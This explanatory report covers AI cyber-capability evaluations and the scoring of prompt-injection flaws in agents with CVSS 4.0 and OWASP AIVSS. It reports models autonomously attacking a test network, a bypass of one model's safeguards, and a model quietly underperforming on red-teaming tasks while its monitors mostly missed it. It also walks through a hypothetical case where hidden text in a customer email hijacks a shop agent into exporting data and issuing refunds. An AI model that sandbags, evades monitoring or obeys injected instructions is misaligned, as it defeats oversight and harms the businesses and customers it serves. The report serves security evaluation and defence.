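The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published an unusually well-documented example on 1 December 2026. It tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built as a cyber range, an environment in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

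AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges. One of those, The Last Ones, had about 20 machines and a route that AISI had deliberately left for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a business network that had gone through a security design review and contained no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

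The models received a goal and control of the systems in the research part of the network, but no hints or human help. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut off the twelfth. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The much-quoted 5 hours 18 minutes was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

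Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's caveats, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds others. It helps to sort them by whether they push the result up or down.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Easier than for a user of the public model |
| Automated protection, but nobody responding to alerts | Easier than a network with a security team |
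| One Windows protection off, and software updates from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully protected, up-to-date network |
| A setup error that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended | Easier than starting from outside |
| No internet access and no human guidance | Harder than for most attackers |
| A small network without cloud services or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |

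The result is strong evidence of capability. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven put it above 76%. AISI also reported that both models did original security research and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide might have improved it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less reassuring for the same reason, since AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

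But the twelve runs all used one network, so the confidence figures apply only to further runs on that network with the same setup error. To judge how the models would do elsewhere, evaluators would have to test them on several networks with different protections.

### What the test leaves open about a defended network

An attack on a defended company has to get past more obstacles than Zero Energy contained. Its chance of success is roughly

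P(success) = P(gets in) × P(avoids detection for long enough, once in) × P(reaches the goal, if undetected)

Zero Energy measured the last factor. The setup error made the first unclear, because the models had no login details but in effect started as an intruder who already had a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. The middle factor is unknown because nobody was monitoring the network. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a security team time to react if it noticed the attack. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

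An outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that evading detection, the middle factor, may be the hardest for these models. The security company Irregular tested the model on separate, smaller tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Short tasks can't establish how a long attack would go, but these results don't show evasion improving as fast as the other skills.

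### How AISI linked the result to the "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already rated both models Critical when AISI published its results, which AISI said supported the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new, complete attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Thesis9 notes that AISI's results are relevant to this second criterion.

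The match with the definition is good on novelty and the high-level goal, but weaker on "end to end" and "hardened". An attack is only partly end to end if it starts with access the attacker should have had to gain. "Hardened" could describe a network with strong settings or one that also has people defending it. Irregular reported that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI reported success on a network it regarded as hardened. The two evaluators used different targets, so both can be right. OpenAI could avoid some of this dispute by stating in the definition which defences a hardened target has.

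None of this makes the rating unreasonable. OpenAI has to decide on protections before it knows who will obtain the model and what they will use it against, and the test left no serious doubt that the models could attack a well-configured network that nobody was monitoring.

### Do permissive assumptions overstate the risk?

In its account of an incident during a test in July 2026, AISI explained that it tests models with safeguards off because it wants conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It added that the public does not get models in that form. Whether safeguards-off testing is a sensible basis for a rating depends largely on how long the safeguards will stop such attackers.

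Safeguards on closed models may not hold attackers back for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Nobody has tested whether the same lag applies to Zero Energy, but if it does, downloadable models could match GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra there in the first half of 2027. Attackers also get access to closed models through illegal resellers, the NCSC warned in November (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

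Safeguards can also fail while the developer still controls the model. AISI found a single method that bypassed the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra is more robust. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to evade its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI's monitoring may catch a persistent attacker, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

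Operators make mistakes with their settings, and this argument applies most directly to the shop. In a two-week exercise, AISI used AI models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform and found several real ones. The setup error in Zero Energy is another example, and AISI had help from outside specialists. In other tests in 2026, evaluators connected models to the internet by mistake. A shop owner adding a plugin has much less help than any of these organisations.

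Testers also have limited time and money. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. A model may also hold back during testing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on tasks such as testing AI systems for weaknesses, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. Assuming generous access partly makes up for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't help testers tell whether the model was trying.

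The main evidence for overstatement is that real attacks lagged behind the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November.

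Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which weakens that argument but does not refute it. The NCSC said the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability. Their advantage was speed and low cost. The kind of original research that impressed AISI in Zero Energy has therefore not driven these attacks, and a company that read only that result might spend money on the wrong defences.

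Permissive assumptions have a more basic drawback for someone rating a deployment, because removing every limit also removes the differences between set-ups A, B and C. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) regards most controls as unnecessary overhead when an agent only reads, its mistakes do little harm, and someone is there to correct it. Set-up A is close to this case.

Identifying the decision that the evaluation informs settles much of the dispute. A developer releasing a model decides once for every future deployment, and cannot recall the weights once they are published, so it should test with everything permitted. The shop can change its settings in an afternoon, so it should rate the reasonable worst case of its own deployment and use typical settings to estimate how often trouble will occur. If it runs set-up A, it can rate A, as long as it has checked that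 the limits hold and will reassess before loosening them.

Evaluators testing propensity need to decide separately whether to leave safeguards on. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute turned off the filters that block unauthorised hacking to see what the model would attempt. The shop's owner needs a test with filters off to learn how often the agent obeys a stranger, and one with filters on to learn how often money leaves the account.

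### Assumptions every report should state

A reader can apply a result to another deployment only by comparing the conditions. Every report should therefore state:

- which of the four assumptions the evaluator chose, and which decision the result is meant to inform;
- the exact version of the model, and separately whether its filters and its training to refuse were in place;
- the inventory of the agent's configuration, marking anything that real users would not get;
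- whether each downstream system was real or simulated;
- where the agent started, what it knew, and whether it could reach the internet;
- which defences were running, whether anyone was responding to alerts, and whether setting off an alert had any consequence;
- who the evaluator imagined as the attacker or user, and how much human help the agent received;
- the limits on time, money, tokens and attempts, with the number of runs that failed, succeeded or stopped early;
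- what counted as success, and whether that included blocked attempts;
- any sign that the model held back or recognised the test;
- every setup error the evaluator knows about, with a judgement of whether it made the task easier or harder.

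## Scoring a configuration-dependent flaw with CVSS

An evaluator who finds a flaw in an agent has to tell other people how serious it is. Security teams usually do this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security teams, owns CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

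CVSS rates one flaw in one product. It can rate a prompt-injection flaw if the scorer treats the agent as the product, and the mailbox, database and payment service as systems the attack may damage. Recording that the damage depends on settings is harder. CVSS 4.0 has several places for that information, and FIRST's instructions for using them conflict.

### Who sets which part of a score

The scorer picks a value for each metric in a list, such as whether the attack works over a network. The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), sorts the metrics into four groups.

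| Group | What it records | Who sets it | If nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How the attack works and what it damages | The vendor, or someone scoring for the vendor | There is no score |
| Threat | Whether anyone has published an exploit or reported attacks | The operator | The formula assumes that attacks are happening |
| Environmental | How the operator's systems differ from the Base assumptions, and how much they matter | The operator | The Base values stand, and the formula assumes the systems matter a great deal |
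| Supplemental | Extra facts, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack | The vendor, if it wishes | Nothing changes, because this group never affects the score |

Five of the eleven Base metrics describe the attack: its route (Attack Vector, AV), the defences it must get round (Attack Complexity, AC), the conditions it needs (Attack Requirements, AT), the access the attacker must already have (Privileges Required, PR) and whether a user has to do something (User Interaction, UI). The other six describe damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Three (VC, VI, VA) cover the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and three (SC, SI, SA) cover subsequent systems, which are any other systems the attack harms.

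Scorers record their choices as a line of abbreviations called a vector. For example, AT:P means that Attack Requirements are Present. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too. It also asks that each score carry a label, which is CVSS-B for Base metrics alone, with a T added for Threat metrics and an E for Environmental ones. A 7 labelled CVSS-BTE takes account of a real deployment, while a 7 labelled CVSS-B does not.

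Most scores people see are Base scores. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies Base assessments and leaves the Threat and Environmental metrics to its readers. In January 2026, FIRST published the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* to help operators fill in those metrics. The guide estimates that only three to five percent of catalogued flaws have known exploits. Without a Threat value, a flaw gets the same score as if it had a known exploit. In one of the guide's examples, recording that only a proof of concept existed lowered the score from 7.3 to 6.4.

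Threat data will give the shop little help. Public catalogues list exploited flaws by CVE number, which a flaw receives when someone enters it in the international CVE catalogue. A weakness that comes from one shop's mix of plugins and limits has no such number. The shop therefore has to adjust its score mainly through the Environmental metrics, which start from the vendor's Base values.

### Attack Requirements and Attack Complexity

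FIRST defines Attack Requirements as the "prerequisite deployment and execution conditions or variables of the vulnerable system" that make the attack possible. The value is None if an attacker can expect to reach and exploit the flaw in all or most installations, and Present if the attack depends on specific conditions. FIRST's two examples of such conditions are a race condition, where the attack must land at the right moment, and an attack that works only from the network path between the victim and a server.

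Attack Complexity covers security measures. It is High if the attacker must get around something whose main purpose is to stop attacks, such as the random placement of data in memory, or must first obtain a secret key. Otherwise it is Low. Attack Requirements covers conditions that have another purpose, or none, and arise from how people deploy and run the system. FIRST's practical test for telling the two apart is whether an attack can succeed when the attacker does nothing about the condition. The attack always fails if it is a Complexity condition, but may occasionally succeed if it is a Requirements condition.

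For the shop's agent, a filter that strips hidden text from email belongs under Attack Complexity, and the need for a connected refund tool belongs under Attack Requirements. A model's training to resist injection is harder to classify. It could belong under Attack Complexity because developers add it for security, or under Attack Requirements because an attacker who makes no special effort to beat it may still succeed occasionally, as with a race condition.

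Fortunately, this dispute has no effect on the number. CVSS 4.0 allows about 15 million vectors that can affect the score. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them with the method chess federations use to rank players. One of the things that decides a vector's group is its combination of AC and AT, which has only two levels:

level 0 if AC = Low and AT = None

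level 1 otherwise

The formula slightly lowers the score of a vector that is less severe than the top of its group. The size of the deduction depends on the gap to the next level down, and the formula omits that part of the deduction for metrics with no lower level. The lowest level for AC and AT is 1, so Low complexity with requirements Present, High complexity with requirements None, and High complexity with requirements Present all produce the same score when the other metrics match.

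Attack Requirements therefore lower a score only when Attack Complexity is Low. In an example from the FIRST guide for operators, a flaw starts at 9.3, drops to 8.7 behind a firewall, and drops to 7.7 when an intrusion-prevention system makes Attack Complexity High. Setting Attack Requirements to Present then leaves the score at 7.7. The guide's table lists this last step as a change from 9.3 to 7.7, so an operator could wrongly conclude that Attack Requirements lowered the score.

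Version 4.0 therefore only partly solved the problem that led FIRST to create the metric. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that version 3.1 grouped very different obstacles under High complexity, so an attack that had to defeat memory protection got the same score reduction as one that had to be repeated until it won a race condition. Version 4.0 gives the two attacks different vectors but still reduces their scores equally, so anyone who wants to know which kind of obstacle an attacker faces has to read the vector.

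### The assumed-configuration rule

FIRST's CVSS specification gives conflicting guidance on a flaw that is exploitable only when an operator has switched on an optional feature. By the definition of Attack Requirements, the scorer should choose Present. But under another rule in the specification, specific configurations "should not impact any attribute" of the Base assessment, and scorers should assume the system is already in any configuration the attack needs. Attack Requirements is a Base metric, so under that rule its value should be None.

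Version 3.1 had the same rule, but under FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), the scorer assumed the necessary configuration only if it was reasonable. A configuration was unreasonable if it deliberately left the system vulnerable, for instance by disabling security features, or if it went against the vendor's documentation. The 4.0 specification repeats the rule without this limit. The 4.0 user guide still excludes some unreasonable cases, since it defines a "reasonable worst-case" as what remains after discounting unreasonable paths with high impact and low likelihood.

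The limit matters for set-up C. Under the 3.1 wording, a vendor could write in its manual that operators must never connect the refund tool without a cap, and then score the flaw as if every shop had one. The warning would lower the score even though many operators never read it. Under the 4.0 wording, the scorer would have to assume the cap is missing. This is fairer to the shops that missed the warning, but scorers who took the wording literally could also hold a vendor responsible for a configuration that no competent operator would run.

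Version 3.1 had no Attack Requirements metric for its rule to conflict with, but scorers still disagreed. The security company Assured gives the example of a system that is vulnerable only when a certain option is enabled. It was unclear whether Attack Complexity should be High in that case. Assured expected the new Attack Requirements metric to make such cases much clearer.

FIRST's later guidance doesn't say which instruction takes precedence, but two documents support recording the condition. FIRST's worked example for a flaw in the nginx web server, described below, sets Attack Requirements to Present because the flaw depends on a non-default module and setting. The 2026 guide tells operators to set Modified Attack Requirements, the Environmental version of the metric, using their records of how they configure machines. That advice would make little sense if the metric did not cover configuration.

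The most workable reading is to use Attack Requirements to record that the flaw depends on the configuration, and to assume that configuration when choosing the other ten values. This doesn't fit the rule's words "any attribute", but it preserves information that a literal reading would discard, and it agrees with FIRST's example.

FIRST's advice on software libraries also helps, because a library's author, like the maker of an agent product, can't know how others will use it. FIRST tells the scorer to assume the reasonable worst case and, where possible, to write the assumptions down. Each product that includes the library then needs its own assessment, and a product that never calls the faulty function scores 0.

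The answer can also depend on which product someone is scoring. In set-up C, the export function was on when the shop installed the plugin. If the plugin is the vulnerable system, Attack Requirements are None, because most of its installations have the function on. If the agent is the vulnerable system, Attack Requirements are Present, because few of its installations include the plugin. Shipping the plugin with the function off would change the plugin's value from None to Present, just as it would improve the result of a test of default settings.

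### Two nginx flaws with the same precondition

Two flaws in nginx's optional module for streaming MP4 video show how much the choice affects the score. A server is vulnerable only if its copy of nginx was built with that module and its configuration file turns the module on with the mp4 directive. The attacker must also get the server to process a specially made media file, which can corrupt the server's memory.

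Cyphere's *Understanding the latest CVSS 4.0* (2023) reproduces FIRST's scoring of the older flaw, CVE-2022-41741. FIRST set Attack Requirements to Present, reasoning that neither the module nor the directive is a default in the open-source edition. The official record of the newer flaw, CVE-2026-32647, is F5's *NGINX ngx_http_mp4_module vulnerability* (2026). It describes the same module and directive, but F5, the company behind nginx, set Attack Requirements to None.

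| | CVE-2022-41741 | CVE-2026-32647 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | FIRST, as an example | F5, the vendor |
| Attack | AV:L/AC:L/**AT:P**/PR:L/UI:N | AV:L/AC:L/**AT:N**/PR:L/UI:N |
| Damage to the server | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H |
| Damage beyond it | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
| CVSS 4.0 Base score | 7.3 | 8.5 |

The other ten values are identical, so Attack Requirements account for the entire 1.2-point gap. FIRST's 4.0 user guide gives the same vector the same score in an unrelated example, so F5 calculated the 8.5 correctly.

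Scorers had already disagreed about the older flaw under version 3.1. FIRST's example rated its complexity High and scored it 7.0, while OSV's *CVE-2022-41741* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists Low complexity and a score of 7.8. With the new metric, which was supposed to settle this kind of disagreement, the gap here grew from 0.8 to 1.2 points.

F5 gives no reason in its record for choosing None. It may have applied the assumed-configuration rule literally. It may also have had a different product in mind, since its record covers the paid edition, NGINX Plus, as well as the open-source edition that FIRST mentions in its reasoning. The problem with the rule is that either choice is defensible.

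Both scores fall in the High band, so the difference wouldn't affect a company that treats all High flaws alike. But a company that patches everything above 8.0 within a week would apply that deadline to the newer flaw and not the older one, even though the vectors show equal damage and both flaws need the same settings.

Neither number suits a particular server very well. If the mp4 directive is absent, the attack can't work, so the score should be 0 by the reasoning FIRST applies to libraries. If the directive is present, the condition is already met, so the operator can set Modified Attack Requirements to None, which gives 8.5. FIRST allows Environmental metrics to raise a score as well as lower it. The 7.3 is a compromise between these two cases.

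An operator without the directive can't get a score of 0 by changing Modified Attack Requirements, because it has the same two values as Attack Requirements and neither means "the condition is absent here". The operator has to set every damage metric to None instead. A shop without a refund tool has to do the same.

### Where the agent ends and the downstream system begins

For the nginx flaws, all the recorded damage is to the server itself. Most of the harm from the shop's agent happens elsewhere, so the scorer has to decide which systems count as part of the agent and which are subsequent systems.

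FIRST treats two systems as one when one exists only to serve the other, as with a database that only a smart speaker uses. By that test, a mailbox that only the agent uses is part of the agent. The customer database also serves the shop's other software, and the payment service belongs to another company with its own security policy, so both look like subsequent systems.

Some of FIRST's examples, however, weigh against counting an impact on a subsequent system. In its user guide, FIRST says that a web application flaw that exposes the application's database does not usually affect a subsequent system if the application and the database share credentials. An agent that logs in to the customer database with a shared account is in much the same position. In another example, an application already gives users restricted access to shared resources, and a flaw lets an attacker reach more of them.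 FIRST counts no subsequent impact because a valid path across the boundary already existed.

The shop's operator created such a path by giving the agent a payment key. FIRST also defines a subsequent system as one whose security policy the attack violates. In set-up C, the payment service receives a properly authorised request for an amount it allows, so it is hard to identify a policy of the service that the attack violates. A strict scorer could therefore conclude that sending the shop's money to a stranger does no damage to a subsequent system.

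That reading would make CVSS nearly useless for describing agents, because agents are meant to use valid paths into other systems. A better test is whether the owner of the downstream system, or of the money and data in it, would have permitted the action. The shop would not have permitted the refund, so the damage counts.

For a remote attack that needs no special conditions and does High damage to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, FIRST gives a score of 9.3 if no other system is harmed. *Worked Examples*, an unofficial guide that uses FIRST's calculator, gives 10.0, its top score, if the damage to subsequent systems is also High. Counting the harm to subsequent systems therefore adds at most 0.7 points in this case, and both scores are rated Critical.

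### Scoring the shop's hidden-text flaw

Suppose the company that sells the shop its agent learns that the harness does not remove or mark invisible text in emails before passing them to the model. The company has to publish one Base score for all its customers, so it takes set-up C as its reasonable worst case. The shop then adjusts the values to its own set-up.

| Metric | Base | Set-up C | Set-up A | Reason |
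|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network | The agent fetches the email itself |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | Low | No filter stands in the way |
| Attack Requirements | Present | None | None | The Base damage needs two optional tools. C has them, and the smaller damage in A doesn't need them |
| Privileges Required | None | None | None | Anyone can write to the shop |
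| User Interaction | None | None | Active | In A, an employee has to send the draft |
| Agent's confidentiality | High | High | Low | C can send out the whole mailbox, while a draft in A might quote a few lines |
| Agent's integrity | High | High | Low | In C, the attacker directs what the agent does. In A, the attacker alters a draft |
| Downstream confidentiality | High | High | Low | All customer records in C, a few order details in A |
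| Downstream integrity | High | High | None | Uncapped refunds in C, no refund tool in A |
| Availability, both | None | None | None | The attack stops nothing from working |

The company's Base vector is

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:N/SC:H/SI:H/SA:N`

A shop running set-up C adds `/MAT:N`, where the M stands for "modified". A shop running set-up A adds `/MAT:N/MUI:A/MVC:L/MVI:L/MSC:L/MSI:N`.

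With that change, set-up C falls in the same group as the vector that scores 10.0. The formula subtracts a little because availability is unharmed, so set-up C scores just under 10, which is higher than the company's own Base score. Set-up A falls in the same group as a database flaw that FIRST scored 5.1, so it scores about 5, or Medium. The same flaw therefore scores roughly twice as high in set-up C as in set-up A, which a customer who saw only the Base score would not know.

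Several of these values are debatable. Under FIRST's guidance, Attack Vector is Network only if the vulnerable system itself receives the malicious data. If a separate mail program saved attachments to a folder and the agent read them there, the value would be Local, even though the stranger sent the same email.

The High values for downstream damage depend on how far the scorer follows the attack. FIRST tells scorers to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password, and the scorer counts only the password's disclosure because nobody knows whether the attacker has anywhere to use it. By analogy, a company that doesn't know which tools its customers have connected might count only the hijacked agent and leave out the refunds. The advice on libraries supports counting the refunds, because it is foreseeable that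 a customer would connect a refund tool to a customer-service agent.

FIRST's method for chains of flaws lets a scorer combine the ease of exploiting one flaw with the serious damage caused by another. It does not help with set-up C, where only the first link is a flaw, because the export function and the email tool both work as their makers intended.

The User Interaction value for set-up A depends on whether the employee reads the drafts. FIRST recommends validating a control before lowering a score because of it. The shop could do this by putting a few doctored drafts in the queue and counting how many the employee stops. If the employee sends them all, the shop should not use the approval step to lower the score.

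### Differences between set-ups that the score misses

Set-up B shows a less visible problem. The agent can issue refunds, but the $50 cap limits the damage to the payment service, so downstream integrity is Low. FIRST's formula groups the three metrics for downstream damage into a top level for danger to human safety, a middle level for any High value, and a bottom level for everything else. Low and None are both in the bottom level, and the formula makes no deduction within a level that has nothing below it. Changing downstream integrity from Low to None therefore leaves the score the same, provided that some other damage keeps it above zero.

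So the score would be the same if set-up B had no refund tool. If the damage to the agent itself is Low in both A and B, B still scores higher than A, but only because no employee has to press "send". If forty emails each obtain $50, the shop loses $2,000, but the score stays the same.

The operator can't correct for this by marking the payment service as important. The three Security Requirements in the Environmental group record how much the operator depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they apply only to the vulnerable system. Subsequent systems, where an agent does most of its harm, have no equivalent. FIRST advises a High integrity requirement for devices that hold payment transactions or personal data, but High is already the default, so selecting it doesn't raise the score.

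FIRST also places monetary losses and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS. Those two quantities matter most to a shop deciding on a refund cap or an export right. The inventory from earlier in the assessment records them, so the evaluator should publish the relevant entries, such as "refunds up to $50, no daily limit", alongside the vector.

CVSS also does not score how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. Two shops would have identical vectors even if one used the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition and the other used the least resistant. A related Supplemental metric records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack against many targets, but it does not change the score.

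### How often raters disagree

Scorers disagree about ordinary software too. The organisation that reports a flaw often supplies a score, and NVD's analysts sometimes score it themselves. NVD publishes comparisons of the two sets of scores. Each comparison covers 40 flaws and the eight Base metrics of CVSS version 3.1, or 320 values.

NVD and CISA, both US government bodies, agreed on 252 of the 320 values, or 78.8% (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*, 2026). NVD's agreement was 80.6% with the software platform GitHub (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 05/02/2026*, 2026) and 81.9% with the manufacturer Siemens (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Siemens AG as of 07/15/2026*, 2026). Agreement was much lower, at 65.0%, in an older comparison with VulDB, a private vulnerability database (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as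 of 12/01/2022*, 2022).

A CVSS score depends on all eight values in its vector. If two bodies agreed on 80% of values and their disagreements fell at random, they would produce the same vector for only about one flaw in six. The disagreements probably cluster on difficult flaws, so more vectors probably match than that. For one flaw, GitHub and NVD agreed on just two of the eight values, which would be very unlikely if disagreements were spread evenly.

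The scores can therefore differ widely. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and NVD both scored CVE-2024-24594, a flaw in ClearML, a platform for running machine-learning projects. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025), the two agreed on four of the eight values. HiddenLayer judged that the attack required no user action and that the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability was High. NVD's analyst thought that a user had to open or click something, that the leaked information did not appear sensitive, and that the effect on integrity was not critical.

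Under the 3.1 formula, HiddenLayer's values give 9.9 (Critical), and NVD's give 6.5 at most (Medium). ClearML is not an agent, but anyone scoring the shop's agent has to make the same judgements. They have to decide whether an employee who skims a draft counts as a user who has to act, and whether a leaked delivery address is sensitive.

NVD's stated reasons suggest that many disagreements come from missing information. Its analysts set the attack vector to Network for one of GitHub's flaws because they lacked the details to choose anything else, and they set attack complexity to Low for one of VulDB's because they could find no race condition or secret that an attacker would need. An outside scorer will usually know even less about an agent, because operators rarely publish their agents' tools and limits. Publishing an inventory of these would remove some of the disagreement.

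The comparisons measure only agreement with NVD, whose analysts can also be wrong, and some matches occur by luck because each metric has only two to four values. They also cover version 3.1, which has no Attack Requirements metric. The two nginx flaws do involve that metric, but one pair of cases can't show how common the problem is.

Even FIRST's CVSS 4.0 user guide contains a mistake. In its example of a leaked administrator password, the text describes only a loss of confidentiality, but the vector records no confidentiality impact and High availability impact.

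### Severity is not risk

FIRST usually answers complaints about Base scores by saying that the scores measure severity and that nobody should use them alone to assess risk. It said this in the CVSS 3.1 documents and repeated it in version 4.0. Its user guide describes a score with Threat and Environmental metrics as "much closer" to risk.

This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a Base score of 9 as a forecast. If the shop runs set-up A, a Base score near the top of the scale is no reason to panic. But the answer doesn't explain why two competent bodies give different severities to the same flaw. The Base score is also less separate from environment and likelihood than FIRST suggests. FIRST describes it as independent of the environment in which the vulnerable system runs, yet whether Attack Requirements are None depends partly on how many installations meet the condition, which is a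 fact about environments and bears on likelihood.

Other organisations have based rules on the score anyway. According to FIRST's 2019 guide, the payment card industry's security standard required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Set-up A, at about 5, would fail that rule along with set-up C, so keeping the refund tool away from its agent would not help the shop pass.

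Letting operators adjust the score creates a risk that they will set it too low. In one example in the FIRST guide for operators, network, system and user controls lower a flaw's score from 9.3 to 1.0, and the absence of reported exploits lowers it to 0.1. Each step may be justified, but an operator who wants a low score has many chances to claim a control that doesn't work. FIRST lets operators and their auditors decide how to document such changes.

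An evaluator who scores an agent with CVSS should publish the full vector with its label, name the configuration that the Base values assume, and explain the choice for Attack Requirements in a sentence. If that choice is in doubt, the evaluator can give the score for both values, which adds only one line. FIRST already permits several Base scores for one flaw when they apply to different versions or platforms, and requires the highest if only one is given. Extending this rule to configurations would be a small step, and would also help users of schemes that start from a CVSS score, such as OWASP's AIVSS, because a disputed value for Attack Requirements carries over into their results.

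## Scoring systems made for agents

FIRST designed CVSS for ordinary software, so a CVSS score does not reflect how freely an agent acts or how much it can spend. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for these differences. AIVSS raises a flaw's CVSS score according to the features of the agent that has the flaw. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) gives 19 March 2026 as the release date of version 0.8, which was still current in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion.

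Other schemes rate the whole deployment, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it, or replace the number with a decision tree.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

The assessor scores ten features of the agent, giving each 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is unrestricted. The total is the factor sum. Two formulas then produce the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

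AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.0 (the default) for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

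Suppose the vendor of the shop's agent finds a second flaw, with a CVSS Base score of 5.8, that is less serious than the hidden-text one. The table below gives the scores for the three set-ups with the default multipliers, assuming that the harness keeps only the current conversation in memory.

| Factor | What it measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0 | 1 | 1 |
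| Tools | Breadth and power of the tools | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | Whether ordinary language drives actions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | How much surrounding data shapes decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varying behaviour for the same input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why the agent acted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory between sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
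| Identity | Taking on other roles or permissions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Reliance on other agents or services | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **2** | **5** | **8** |
| **Uplift** | | **0.8** | **2.0** | **3.3** |
| **AIVSS score** | | **6.6 (Medium)** | **7.8 (High)** | **9.1 (Critical)** |

In set-up C the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 3.26, which raises the score to 9.06 (9.1 after rounding). The vendor's Base score would be 5.8 for all three set-ups, so AIVSS separates configurations that have the same Base score.

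A single disputed score can change a label, though. C gets 1 for identity because its agent uses the manager's own login, and OWASP gives 1 to comparable cases in its examples. Another assessor might give 0.5 because the agent never chooses between logins. That change alone would lower C to 8.9, which is High.

AIVSS also gives every factor the same weight. Removing the refund cap from set-up B would raise its tools score from 0.5 to 1 but its AIVSS score by only 0.2. Raising the cap from $50 to $500 might not change either score, because the tool would still count as limited.

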